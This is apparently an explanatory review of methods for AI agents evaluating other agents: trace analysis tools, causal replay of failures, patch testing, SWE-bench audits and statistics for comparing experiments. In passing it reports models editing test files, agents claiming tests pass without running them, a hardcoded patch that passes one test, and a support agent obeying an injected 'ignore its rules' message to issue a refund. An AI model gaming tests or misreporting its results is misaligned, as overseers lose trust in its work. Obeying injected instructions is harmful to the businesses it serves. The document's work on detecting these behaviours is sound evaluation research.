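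The 14.2-point gap between the two groups of engineers is better evidence, and is unlikely to be due to chance differences between the engineers (p = 0.016). However, everyone in a group read the same report, so the experiment compared only two reports. Another run of either system might produce a better or worse one.

There is little evidence that the reports helped on APEX-Agents. The gain over the original scaffold was about one and a half tasks out of 144, and the 19.4% baseline came from a single run. Elsewhere in the paper, five runs of the unmodified scaffold on the same tasks averaged 21.4%, which is higher than both groups' scores. In the automated experiment, the researchers got 28 solved tasks when they chose the round by its score on separate validation tasks, which is the fair method. The original scaffold averaged 30.8. The paper's higher figure of 42 comes from the round that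 did best on the test itself.

The experiments also suggest which parts of the system matter. Judge models chose the full system's reports in 76% of comparisons. This fell to 66% when general-purpose sub-agents replaced the scouts and investigators, and to 30% with no sub-agents. These choices are weak evidence of accuracy, though. When the researchers deleted findings that another model had rated as unsupported, the judges chose the original reports over the edited ones in 13 of 16 rounds.

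In the automated experiment on APEX-Agents, general-purpose sub-agents solved 31 tasks and the full system solved 34, a difference within the noise. Removing the step where a model reads each trace and fills in columns cut the number solved to 19. So the evidence is stronger for having a model read every trace than for using separate scouts and investigators.

All 951 traces cited in the SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam reports existed. But although the instructions asked for verbatim quotes, only 62% of the quotations for SpreadsheetBench and 41% for Humanity's Last Exam matched the trace word for word. The rest may be fair paraphrases, but a reader can't find them by searching. Software could check each quotation and send mismatches back to the agent.

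An analysis cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on average for these two benchmarks. The longer traces of APEX-Agents raised the cost to about $174.

### Inspect Scout and Docent

Inspect Scout is a library for people who know what they want to detect. UK AISI and the software organisation Meridian Labs built it, according to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. The user writes a scanner, which is either a phrase search or a question for a model, and the library runs it once on each of the traces, 25 at a time by default. The library can import traces from several common logging tools, and it includes a viewer and a way to compare results with human labels.

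The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* library describes a function that numbers messages so that a scanner's explanation can cite the relevant ones. By default, the function leaves out system messages, which usually contain the agent's standing instructions. This shortens the text for a refusal scan, but a scan for policy violations would lack the policy if the developer put it in a system message.

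Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets a coding agent write the analysis. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that coding agents can misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick convenient examples, and that the final report shows none of this. Docent therefore has the agent write its method as a plan that a person can inspect. The plan contains query steps, which select or count traces using exact rules, and reading steps, in which a model reads what a query returned.

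Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example with failed file access. A query selects 100 traces, and a model reads each one separately and describes any attempt to open a file that doesn't exist. A second query collects the 100 descriptions, and one more model call groups them by cause. The user can choose to approve each reading step before it runs. If someone later adds a step, Docent reuses the earlier results and runs only the new part.

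In a demonstration, Claude Code wrote a plan to look for cheating on SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark. The plan was to select 200 successful runs and have GPT-5.5 check each one, and the work took about 15 minutes. A reader can see from the plan's first step that it covers only successful runs, so it would miss attempts to cheat in runs that failed. This limit would be harder to spot in hundreds of lines of a coding agent's log.

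In Docent, a step can cite only the material it received directly, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*. The step that groups 100 descriptions can cite the descriptions but not the traces behind them, so a reader who doubts a group has to go back through the plan.

Docent can also compare two models on the same tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A Transluce case study on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page attributes the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. This explanation is plausible, and giving both models more time would test it directly.

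### Which step caused the failure?

The same kind of test works on a single run. A trace shows what happened once, so a reader can only guess what would have happened if one step had been different. Kapoor et al. had this problem when looking for causes of failure.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent much like the one at the refund desk. A customer's message tells the agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, makes the payment and writes a confirmation. The payment is the visible mistake, but it only carries out the decision made a step earlier. Judge models that read such traces are poor at finding the step that caused the failure. In a benchmark Shah cites, the best of them named the right step about 14% of the time.

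Shah's method is to go back to a step, let the same model choose again, and run everything after it again. The method repeats this many times for each step and records how often the run still ends badly. Since the original run failed, the effect of step k is 1 − P(bad outcome | step k redrawn). Suppose the agent falls for the trick in 40% of attempts when it reaches the decision:

| Step redrawn | Runs that still end badly | Effect |
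|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 0.6 |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 0.6 |
| Make the payment | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because rerunning from the lookup also lets the agent decide again. Shah therefore blames the latest step with an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero, which here is the decision. After that step, choosing again no longer rescues the run.

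The rule's answer can depend on the number of reruns, a weakness that Shah doesn't discuss. If the agent reconsidered at the payment step in 5% of reruns, twenty reruns would probably be too few to establish an effect, but a thousand would be enough, and the blame would move from the decision to the payment.

Two steps can also cause a failure together. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, which each does 30% of the time. Redrawing both steps leaves a 9% chance of failure (0.3 × 0.3). Keeping one original mistake and redrawing the other step raises the chance to 30%, and keeping both mistakes makes failure certain. The increase a mistake causes depends on the order in which the mistakes are counted. It is 0.21 for the first (0.30 − 0.09) and 0.70 for the second (1 − 0.30). The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, averages the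 two and gives each step 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

Other systems change the step instead of redrawing it. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with an alternative, reruns the rest and checks whether the failure becomes a success. This is a good way to find a repair, but weaker evidence of which step caused the failure, because giving the agent the right answer at step 8 may make the run succeed even if the original mistake was at step 2.

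Replay costs money, and later steps may change for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore has an agent compare failed and successful traces first, and uses replay only if the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

An experiment can also reveal causes that are hard to see in any single trace. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe one by Chen and colleagues, who gave models an identically worded wrong claim but varied its apparent source. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it looked like their own earlier reasoning.

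### Is the replay faithful?

A replay is good evidence only if it restores the situation the agent was in. Editing the agent's history is easy, but the systems the agent works with have to match the edited history. If someone deletes an early refund from the trace but leaves it in the payments ledger, the agent faces a situation that could never have occurred. The tools must also be safe to run again. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, since a replay on a live system could pay the customer a second time. Shah has tested the method's accuracy only on small artificial cases where the cause was known, not on real agent failures.

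Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a subtler problem. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same saved state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

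Comparing the copies with each other or comparing final scores would not have revealed the error. The final scores were the same in every case because the script retried failed tools. A model might respond differently to a tool failure at a different moment, but the researchers did not test this. They recommend that before blaming a step based on a replay, people replay the run unchanged and report how often it matches the original. They found no such figure published for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

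## How can an agent check whether a code change works?

An evaluating agent can run copies of a program from before and after a change on the same input and compare the results. Most ordinary software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so if the copies are otherwise identical, any difference in the results comes from the change. Replaying an agent's run is harder, partly because a model may act differently each time.

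Suppose a customer uses a 20% discount code to buy a $40 kettle for $32, but when she returns it, she gets $40 back because of a bug in the refund desk's software. Somebody files a bug report asking for refunds to match what customers paid. A coding agent submits a patch (a proposed code change), and the evaluating agent has to decide whether it works.

### From bug report to verdict

A careful check has six steps:

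1. Restate the requirement as behaviour that a test can observe. Here, the refund should equal the price minus the discount, whatever the item and whatever the discount. The agent should do this before it reads the patch, or it may end up describing what the patch does instead of what the shop wanted.
2. Find the code that calculates refunds and everything else that uses the result, such as the page that shows customers how much they will get back.
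3. Run the existing tests on the old version and then on the new one. Without the first run, the agent might blame the patch for a test that was already failing.
4. Write new tests from the requirement, with inputs that the author of the patch may not have tried.
5. Run the new tests on both versions, and read the error messages to see why a test failed.
6. Report the verdict with the commands, the output from each version, and anything the agent could not test.

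The saved output matters because coding agents sometimes claim that tests pass without running them. The evaluating agent should also use its own clean copy of the tests, since CAISI caught several models editing test files.

SWE-bench applies the before-and-after idea with tests that people wrote. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request that an open-source project has already resolved, and the tests come from the project's own solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, neither of which the coding agent sees. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the fix and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

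Outside a benchmark, the evaluating agent often has to write the tests itself. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) presents EvalAgent, which does this to evaluate other agents. EvalAgent plans the evaluation, writes test cases, adds code to record what the tested agent does, collects the traces, writes and runs the scoring code, and reports its findings with recommendations. The paper argues that ordinary programming skill isn't enough, because designing an evaluation takes more specialised reasoning.

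### A patch that handles only the tested input

The obvious first test for the refund bug is the kettle from the bug report. A bad patch could pass it like this:

```
if price == 40:
    return 32
return price
```

The patch ignores the discount and returns the expected answer for one price. Four new tests show what is wrong with it:

| New test | Correct refund | Old version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|---|
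| $40 kettle, 20% off | $32 | $40 (fails) | $32 (passes) |
| $25 toaster, no discount | $25 | $25 (passes) | $25 (passes) |
| $60 lamp, 10% off | $54 | $60 (fails) | $60 (fails) |
| $40 kettle, no discount | $40 | $40 (passes) | $32 (fails) |

An evaluator that ran only the first two tests would accept the patch. The lamp test shows that the bug remains for other items, and the full-price kettle test shows that the patch created a new bug.

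These are also the only four combinations that a test can produce on two versions. Each one supports a conclusion about the patch, but in each case the test itself may be at fault:

| Old | New | Likely conclusion | What may be wrong with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The patch fixes this case | It expects the wrong answer, or failed on the old version for an unrelated reason |
| Passes | Passes | The patch didn't break this case | It is too weak to fail |
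| Fails | Fails | The patch is incomplete | It demands something nobody asked for, or cannot run |
| Passes | Fails | The patch broke something | It protects behaviour that was supposed to change |

A test that fails before a patch and passes after it is the most persuasive result, but also the easiest to get by mistake when the same agent writes both the patch and the test. An agent that misreads "20% off" as "$20 off" might write a patch that refunds $20 and a test that expects $20. The test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, even though the patch and the test are both wrong. A second agent that writes the test from the bug report alone is less likely to repeat the error, although two models can misread a sentence in the same way.

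The error message can show that a test failed for a reason unrelated to the bug. If a test calls a function that exists only in the patched version, it will crash on the old version whether or not the old version had the bug, so the crash is not evidence that the test can detect the bug.

When a test fails on both versions, the best check is to run it on a solution known to be correct. If it fails there too, the test or its setup is wrong. Benchmarks have such solutions, but a new bug report usually doesn't, so the agent has to check the test against the wording of the requirement. A test that passed before the change and fails now needs the same check. Its author may have copied the expected result from the program's output when that output was already wrong, such as a $40 refund for a discounted kettle. If a test gives different results on repeated runs of the same version, none of the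 four conclusions follows.

A patch can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong for other inputs. An agent can use little compute to try a thousand random prices and discounts and compare each refund with price × (1 − discount/100). That would catch the bad patch almost at once, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in the formula itself, such as leaving out postage that the shop also refunds.

### Agent-as-a-Judge, the first full study

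*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) credits Zhuge and colleagues with being the first to use an agent to evaluate the work of coding agents. Their evaluator works mainly by reading, and none of its eight components writes a test or runs the finished program.

For the study, the team created DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI development tasks. One task is to build a program that recognises emotions in recorded speech. Each task has a list of requirements, 365 in all, and there are also 125 optional preferences. Some requirements depend on others. For instance, the speech program can't save an accuracy figure until it has loaded the data and built a model.

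Three open-source systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, used GPT-4o to attempt every task, with a limit of half an hour. Three of the study's authors then judged the results separately and debated disagreements until they reached a consensus, which served as ground truth. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each met about 29% of the requirements, counting a requirement only if its prerequisites were also met, and completed one task in full. MetaGPT met 7% and completed none.

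To see which components helped, the researchers added them one at a time and measured how often the evaluator agreed with the consensus about OpenHands:

| Component added | What it does | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Decides whether the output meets a requirement | 65.0% |
| Graph | Maps the project's files and their dependencies | 76.0% |
| Read | Opens files, including images and documents | 82.2% |
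| Locate | Finds the files that a requirement refers to | 90.4% |
| Search | Fetches related snippets of code | 86.1% |
| Retrieve | Extracts relevant steps from the trace | 90.2% |
| Planning | Chooses what to do next | 88.5% |
| Memory | Stores earlier verdicts | 88.0% |

If a component caused a significant drop, as search did, the researchers removed it before the next test. Most of the benefit came from finding and opening the right files. Search may have added noise. It might be more useful in a larger project, because these were small enough that a model could usually read all the code. Planning was unstable. Memory was harmful because one wrong verdict could influence the next, and the researchers suspect that after a requirement had passed, the evaluator too easily passed the requirements that depended on it.

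The final version used five components: ask, graph, read, locate and retrieve. Retrieve made almost no difference on OpenHands, but it raised agreement on GPT-Pilot from 83.9% to 86.6%. A component's measured effect depends on the order in which components are tested, since finding the right file helps little if the evaluator can't open it.

### How well did it agree with people?

The next table compares the evaluating agent with a plain judge model and the human raters. The first row is the score a judge would get by always answering "not met", calculated from the human verdicts.

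| Share of verdicts that match the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not met" | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Judge model without the trace | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Judge model with the trace | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Evaluating agent without the trace | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Evaluating agent with the trace | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average single human rater | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
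| Majority vote of the three raters | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

MetaGPT failed most requirements, so a judge could nearly match the judge model's 84.2% there by rejecting everything. On OpenHands, the judge model without the trace did barely better than that strategy would have. It marked 11% of the requirements as met, while people marked 43%.

The evaluating agent did much better, and when given the trace, it agreed with the consensus more often than the average rater did on all three systems. This comparison slightly favours the raters, since each had helped to form the consensus. But the researchers chose the agent's components using some of the same tasks on which they reported its agreement, with no held-out set, so its agreement rates are probably somewhat inflated.

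The consensus also has weaknesses. Before the debate, pairs of raters disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements. One rater wanted code to run and do what the requirement asked, while another judged it only by reading it. Agreement with such raters shows that an evaluator judged the code as they did, which is weaker evidence than a test result.

Good agreement on single requirements can also hide errors about whole tasks. When the evaluating agent had the trace, it judged that GPT-Pilot had completed three of the 55 tasks, but people accepted only one. A user who wants a finished program would care more about that difference than about the 86.6% agreement on single requirements.

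The full human evaluation took 86.5 hours, which would cost about $1,300 at the researchers' assumed wage of $15 an hour. The agent took two hours and cost $31. The paper therefore claims a saving of nearly 98%, but the human figure covers three raters and their debates. A single rater needed about 19 hours, or $290 at the same wage, so the agent cost around a tenth as much as one person. Someone qualified to judge AI code would probably charge more than $15 an hour. The plain judge model finished in 11 minutes but cost $30, nearly as much as the agent, because it had to read material that the agent could skip.

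*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents* criticises DevAI for focusing on whether a program ran and produced output in the right form, and giving too little attention to overall engineering quality.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the coding systems in the study are just as old. Later studies have tested newer evaluating agents on other kinds of work, but the studies described here do not repeat the DevAI experiment.

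*AJ-Bench* compared the same models with and without tools, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77. These gains support letting an evaluator investigate for itself, but the tasks involved web searches, databases, files and office software, not patches. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, so a stronger model can still beat a weaker one that has them.

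More steps helped the evaluator in *AJ-Bench*, but longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode slightly lowered its score.

The comparison by You and colleagues is less encouraging for code. On JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the correct answer from a pair, five evaluators with agent features scored between 40% and 71% on the programming questions. Three reasoning models without those features scored between 43% and 71%. All eight had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that companies now use as evaluators.

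### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench's tests

When an agent evaluates a code change by running tests, its judgment depends on how good the tests are. OpenAI published two audits of SWE-bench benchmarks in 2026, and agents played a much larger part in the second.

| | SWE-bench Verified, February | SWE-Bench Pro, July |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benchmark | 500 tasks | 731 public tasks |
| How tasks were chosen for review | o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automated filter flagged likely faults |
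| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| What agents did | Looked for memorised solutions | Investigated the tasks and tests |
| What people did | At least six engineers reviewed each task | A researcher judged the agents' findings, and five engineers separately reviewed each task |
| Faulty tasks | 59.4% of those reviewed | 200 according to the agents and researcher, 249 according to the engineers |

In February's audit, people judged the tests, and a second team checked any problem an engineer reported. They found that 35.5% of the reviewed tasks had tests that were too strict and 18.8% had tests for features the task description never mentioned. The remaining faults didn't fit either group.

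In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code had to show type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared in the project's own solution but not in the task. Many correct patches crashed the tests because they had no function of that name. Another task described one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

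The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the full benchmark. The true share of the full benchmark is probably higher than 16%, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks.

In this audit, OpenAI also gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the solution, and up to 15 turns to get three other models to reveal what they remembered. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the three models revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. People reviewed the examples of strong contamination that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

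Such memories can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning text shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. An evaluator would have to read the trace to know why the tests passed.

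### Agents as auditors

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Here agents did much of the work that engineers had done in February. After the filter flagged 286 tasks, agents based on OpenAI's Codex examined each one with access to the code and a working copy of the environment. They could run tests, inspect files and study how models had failed. This helped them distinguish task descriptions that lacked necessary information from those a programmer could understand by reading nearby code. Several agents investigated each task independently, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision.

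The engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks. They first formed their own view from the description, tests and reference solution, and could then consult the automated analysis. They marked 87% of the flagged tasks as broken, compared with 70% for the agents and researcher. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a task, which suggests that the filter raised few outright false alarms. However, the engineers saw only flagged tasks and could read the automated analysis before they finished, which may have influenced their labels. Including some unflagged tasks would have tested this, but OpenAI doesn't mention any.

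Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed, and the 30% estimate could be too low.

The two groups differed most over weak tests, which let an incomplete patch pass, as the kettle test did. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%. One reason is that the engineers were more likely to give a task several labels. Another may be that the automated analysis focused on failed attempts. Weak tests are easier to miss that way than overly strict ones, because they produce passes, which an investigator has less reason to examine than a suspicious failure.

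Meanwhile, models had raised the top score on SWE-Bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The new score means about 587 solved tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description left out.

### What maintainers would reject

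Even a sound test can't check everything that matters to maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the source of the finding, mentioned earlier, that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass.

Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To see how consistent their decisions were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of those.

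METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark's. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. If half of the passing patches fall short when the rate is 68%, about 37% would fall short at a rate of 54%, and about 58% at a rate of 80%. In either case, a large gap would remain between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer.

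Maintainers rejected some patches over readability or project standards, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the original problem, even though they had passed every test. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

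METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The models had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise a patch after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier to pass. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

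METR also looked for the opposite error, where the benchmark rejects a patch that a maintainer would accept, and found it in only one of 27 issues. This result and OpenAI's 59.4% can both be true, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing and counted tests that could reject a correct patch. METR counted correct patches that the tests had actually rejected, and its small sample came from just three projects.

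### Can an agent do the maintainer's review?

Tests can't show whether code is readable or well designed, so developers may want an agent to review those qualities too. The evidence for such reviews is mixed so far.

In *Trace2Eval* (2026), agents judged the usability of software that coding agents had written, using a rubric based on what developers care about. The most heavily weighted criteria included whether the software did what the user requested (22.5% of the score) and whether it ran (20%). The evaluating agent matched the final human labels on usability 93.0% of the time, and people matched them 92.9% of the time. Such high agreement is promising, but as with MetaGPT, it means less if nearly all the cases have the same label.

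In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents wrote code to reuse neuroscience data, and other agents rated the decisions they made. The evaluating agents caught most of the bad decisions, but they also flagged many acceptable ones, which was a serious problem. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.25 with a human expert's, compared with 0.61 between two human experts.

Giving the agents a human-written reference solution greatly raised their correlation with the expert, to about 0.50. But someone reviewing a new patch rarely has a correct solution to compare it with.

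The researchers also built a combined evaluator that flags a decision only if two agents both object to it. This removes false alarms that only one agent raises, but not the ones they share, which may be numerous. With the reference solution, the two agents agreed more closely (0.73) than the two people did, which suggests that the agents shared a standard that differed from the human one.

The two studies covered different kinds of questions, which may explain some of the contrast. It is fairly easy to check whether a program runs and does what the user requested, but deciding whether a scientist made a reasonable choice about how to process data depends more on judgement. Many of a maintainer's objections to a patch also depend more on judgement.

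A false alarm wastes less time when a developer can check it quickly. If the reviewing agent claims that the refund patch breaks refunds for full-price kettles, it can attach a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one, and the developer can run it in seconds. If the agent objects that the code is hard to read, it has no such test to attach, so someone has to read the code and decide.

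## How can an agent tell whether one experiment really did better than another?

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small system in which a coding agent runs machine-learning experiments by itself. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, quotes his description. The agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes and reads one number, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent saves the change if the number improved; otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

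The setup makes the runs comparable. Every run gets five minutes, so the agent can't improve the score just by training for longer. The score is in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, and lower is better. Measuring per byte rather than per word fragment keeps scores comparable when the agent changes how the model splits up text. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent may edit only one file, and the code that calculates the score is outside it. As long as that restriction holds, the agent can't improve its score by rewriting the test.

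Kahn reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

The test on a larger model was necessary because a setting that suits a small model may not suit a big one. For example, nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models, had tuned its batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update) on a 12-layer model. According to documentation for nanochat on Mintlify, a 26-layer model did better with twice that batch size, and training took about 5% less time.

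Some critics told Karpathy that companies had run automated searches like this for years under the name AutoML. He replied that the older systems couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. Both kinds of search use a noisy score to compare hundreds of attempts, so a lucky result can look like an improvement in either.

### What luck does to a keep-or-revert rule

Training a model involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training text. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the same code gives slightly different scores with different seeds.

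Suppose an agent tries 100 changes and none of them has any effect, so every score is the same true value plus independent noise. If the agent keeps a change only when it beats the best score so far, it keeps the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and so on. On average it keeps 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2 changes. The best of the hundred will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average by chance alone.

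A lucky score also makes it harder to accept real improvements. If the record is 2.5 standard deviations too good, a later change that really improves the score by one standard deviation has only about a 7% chance of beating it. The agent could avoid this by running the current version again before each comparison, but a useless change would then win about half the time.

If all 700 changes were useless, we would expect about six to be kept, so luck alone probably doesn't explain Karpathy's 20. But useless changes are more likely to be kept just after a large real improvement, because the new version has had only one run and the next few changes have a good chance of beating it by luck. Three large gains, spread evenly over 700 runs, would let through about 19 lucky changes as well. The count of 20 is therefore weak evidence of how many changes really helped. The 11% speed-up is better evidence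 because it comes from a new test, but Karpathy applied the changes together, so it doesn't show which ones helped.

Kahn also reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, got a 19% gain from 37 experiments overnight. Judging this gain requires knowing how much his scores vary between identical runs, because the best of 37 useless changes would look about two standard deviations better than average by chance.

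*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often a simple rule keeps useless changes. Small language models solved school maths problems while another model suggested edits to their instructions. The rule kept any edit that raised the score on a fixed set of 40 problems, and a test on 120 fresh problems then checked whether the edit had helped. In runs where no real improvement was available, the rule kept 13 to 21 edits, and between 72% and 100% of them brought no gain on the fresh problems. The weakest model ended up 4.9 points worse than it started. A test on 120 problems is also noisy, so some edits may have been misjudged, but probably too few to change the conclusion that the rule often keeps useless edits.

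### Margins, repeats and fresh runs

An agent can compare a gain with the normal variation between runs. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system that first estimates σ, the standard deviation between runs of identical code. It accepts a change that beats the current best version by more than 2σ. If the gain is smaller, it reruns the change with a new seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best.

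This is better than accepting any gain, but less strict than it sounds. If the current best has had only one run, a useless change will beat it twice whenever that run is the worst of the three, which happens a third of the time. Because both scores are noisy, a useless change will also clear the 2σ margin on its first run about 8% of the time. Running the current best several times and comparing averages would reduce both errors.

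*ScienceClaw* (2026) compares how many tasks improved with how many got worse. In its example with two test tasks, a useless change has a 10% chance of helping each task and a 10% chance of hurting it. Accepting any change that improves more tasks than it worsens would let this one through 17% of the time. Requiring both tasks to improve cuts that to 1%, but it also lowers the acceptance rate for a useful change, one that helps each task 50% of the time and hurts it 10% of the time, from 65% to 25%. A stricter rule on the same data always rejects more real gains, so reducing both kinds of error requires more data.

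The best result needs a fresh run because the agent selected it for its high score. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures the noise between seeds before it counts any improvement. It then reruns the best version with new seeds and reports the average of those runs, excluding the original winning score. Finally, it removes the agent's edits one at a time to find out which ones matter. The same procedure could show which of Karpathy's 20 changes matter, but it can mislead when two edits have the same effect, because removing only one of them makes no difference.

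New seeds don't help if the agent has fitted its changes to the particular test data. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues that a score used to steer the search can't also be used to certify a discovery, and that discoveries should be confirmed on separate, protected data. It compares the score to code coverage, the share of a program that its tests run. Coverage helps people search for bugs but doesn't prove that they have found one.

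A gain can also be real but too small to matter. *Epi* (2026) describes a research agent for problems such as packing shapes into a small space, where software can check an answer exactly and noise isn't a concern. The agent still has to beat the best known result by a minimum amount, fixed in advance for each problem.

Even with reliable measurements, keeping or reverting one change at a time can miss useful combinations. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) used this method, which gave a clear result for each idea. The paper acknowledges that it restricts the agent to small steps from its current best version. If two changes help only when combined, the agent will test each alone and discard both.

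### A paired comparison on 200 tasks

Suppose version A of the refund agent and version B, with a new prompt, each attempt the same 200 tasks:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 120 | 10 |
| A fails | 20 | 50 |

A solves 130 of 200 tasks (65%) and B solves 140 (70%), so B is ahead by 5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends working with the difference on each task. The difference is +1 for the 20 tasks that only B solved, −1 for the 10 that only A solved, and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.05 and the variance is 30/200 − 0.05², or about 0.1475. The standard error is √(0.1475/200), or 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of 5 ± 5.3 points.

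An agent that compared only the two totals would calculate a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/200), or 4.7 points, which gives an interval of ± 9.2 points. The paired interval is narrower because both versions faced the same tasks, so differences in difficulty largely cancel. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra runs.

B is probably better, but the interval just includes zero. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time. The agent should report a likely improvement and run more tasks.

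Miller also shows how to calculate in advance how many tasks an evaluation needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/δ² tasks. Detecting a true 5-point gain in this example takes about 460 tasks. With only 200, the evaluation would detect it less than half the time.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks are 20 situations reworded ten times each, they contain much less information than 200 separate situations would. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

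The experiments also have to run under similar conditions. *PEAR* (2026), on automated experiments with commercial search systems, warns that changing traffic makes scores from different experiments hard to compare. If A handled the returns after Christmas and B ran during a quiet week in February, the difference in their scores might come from the customers. The calculation also treats every verdict as correct, and repetition doesn't remove an error that the scorer makes every time.

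### How much do repeated runs differ?

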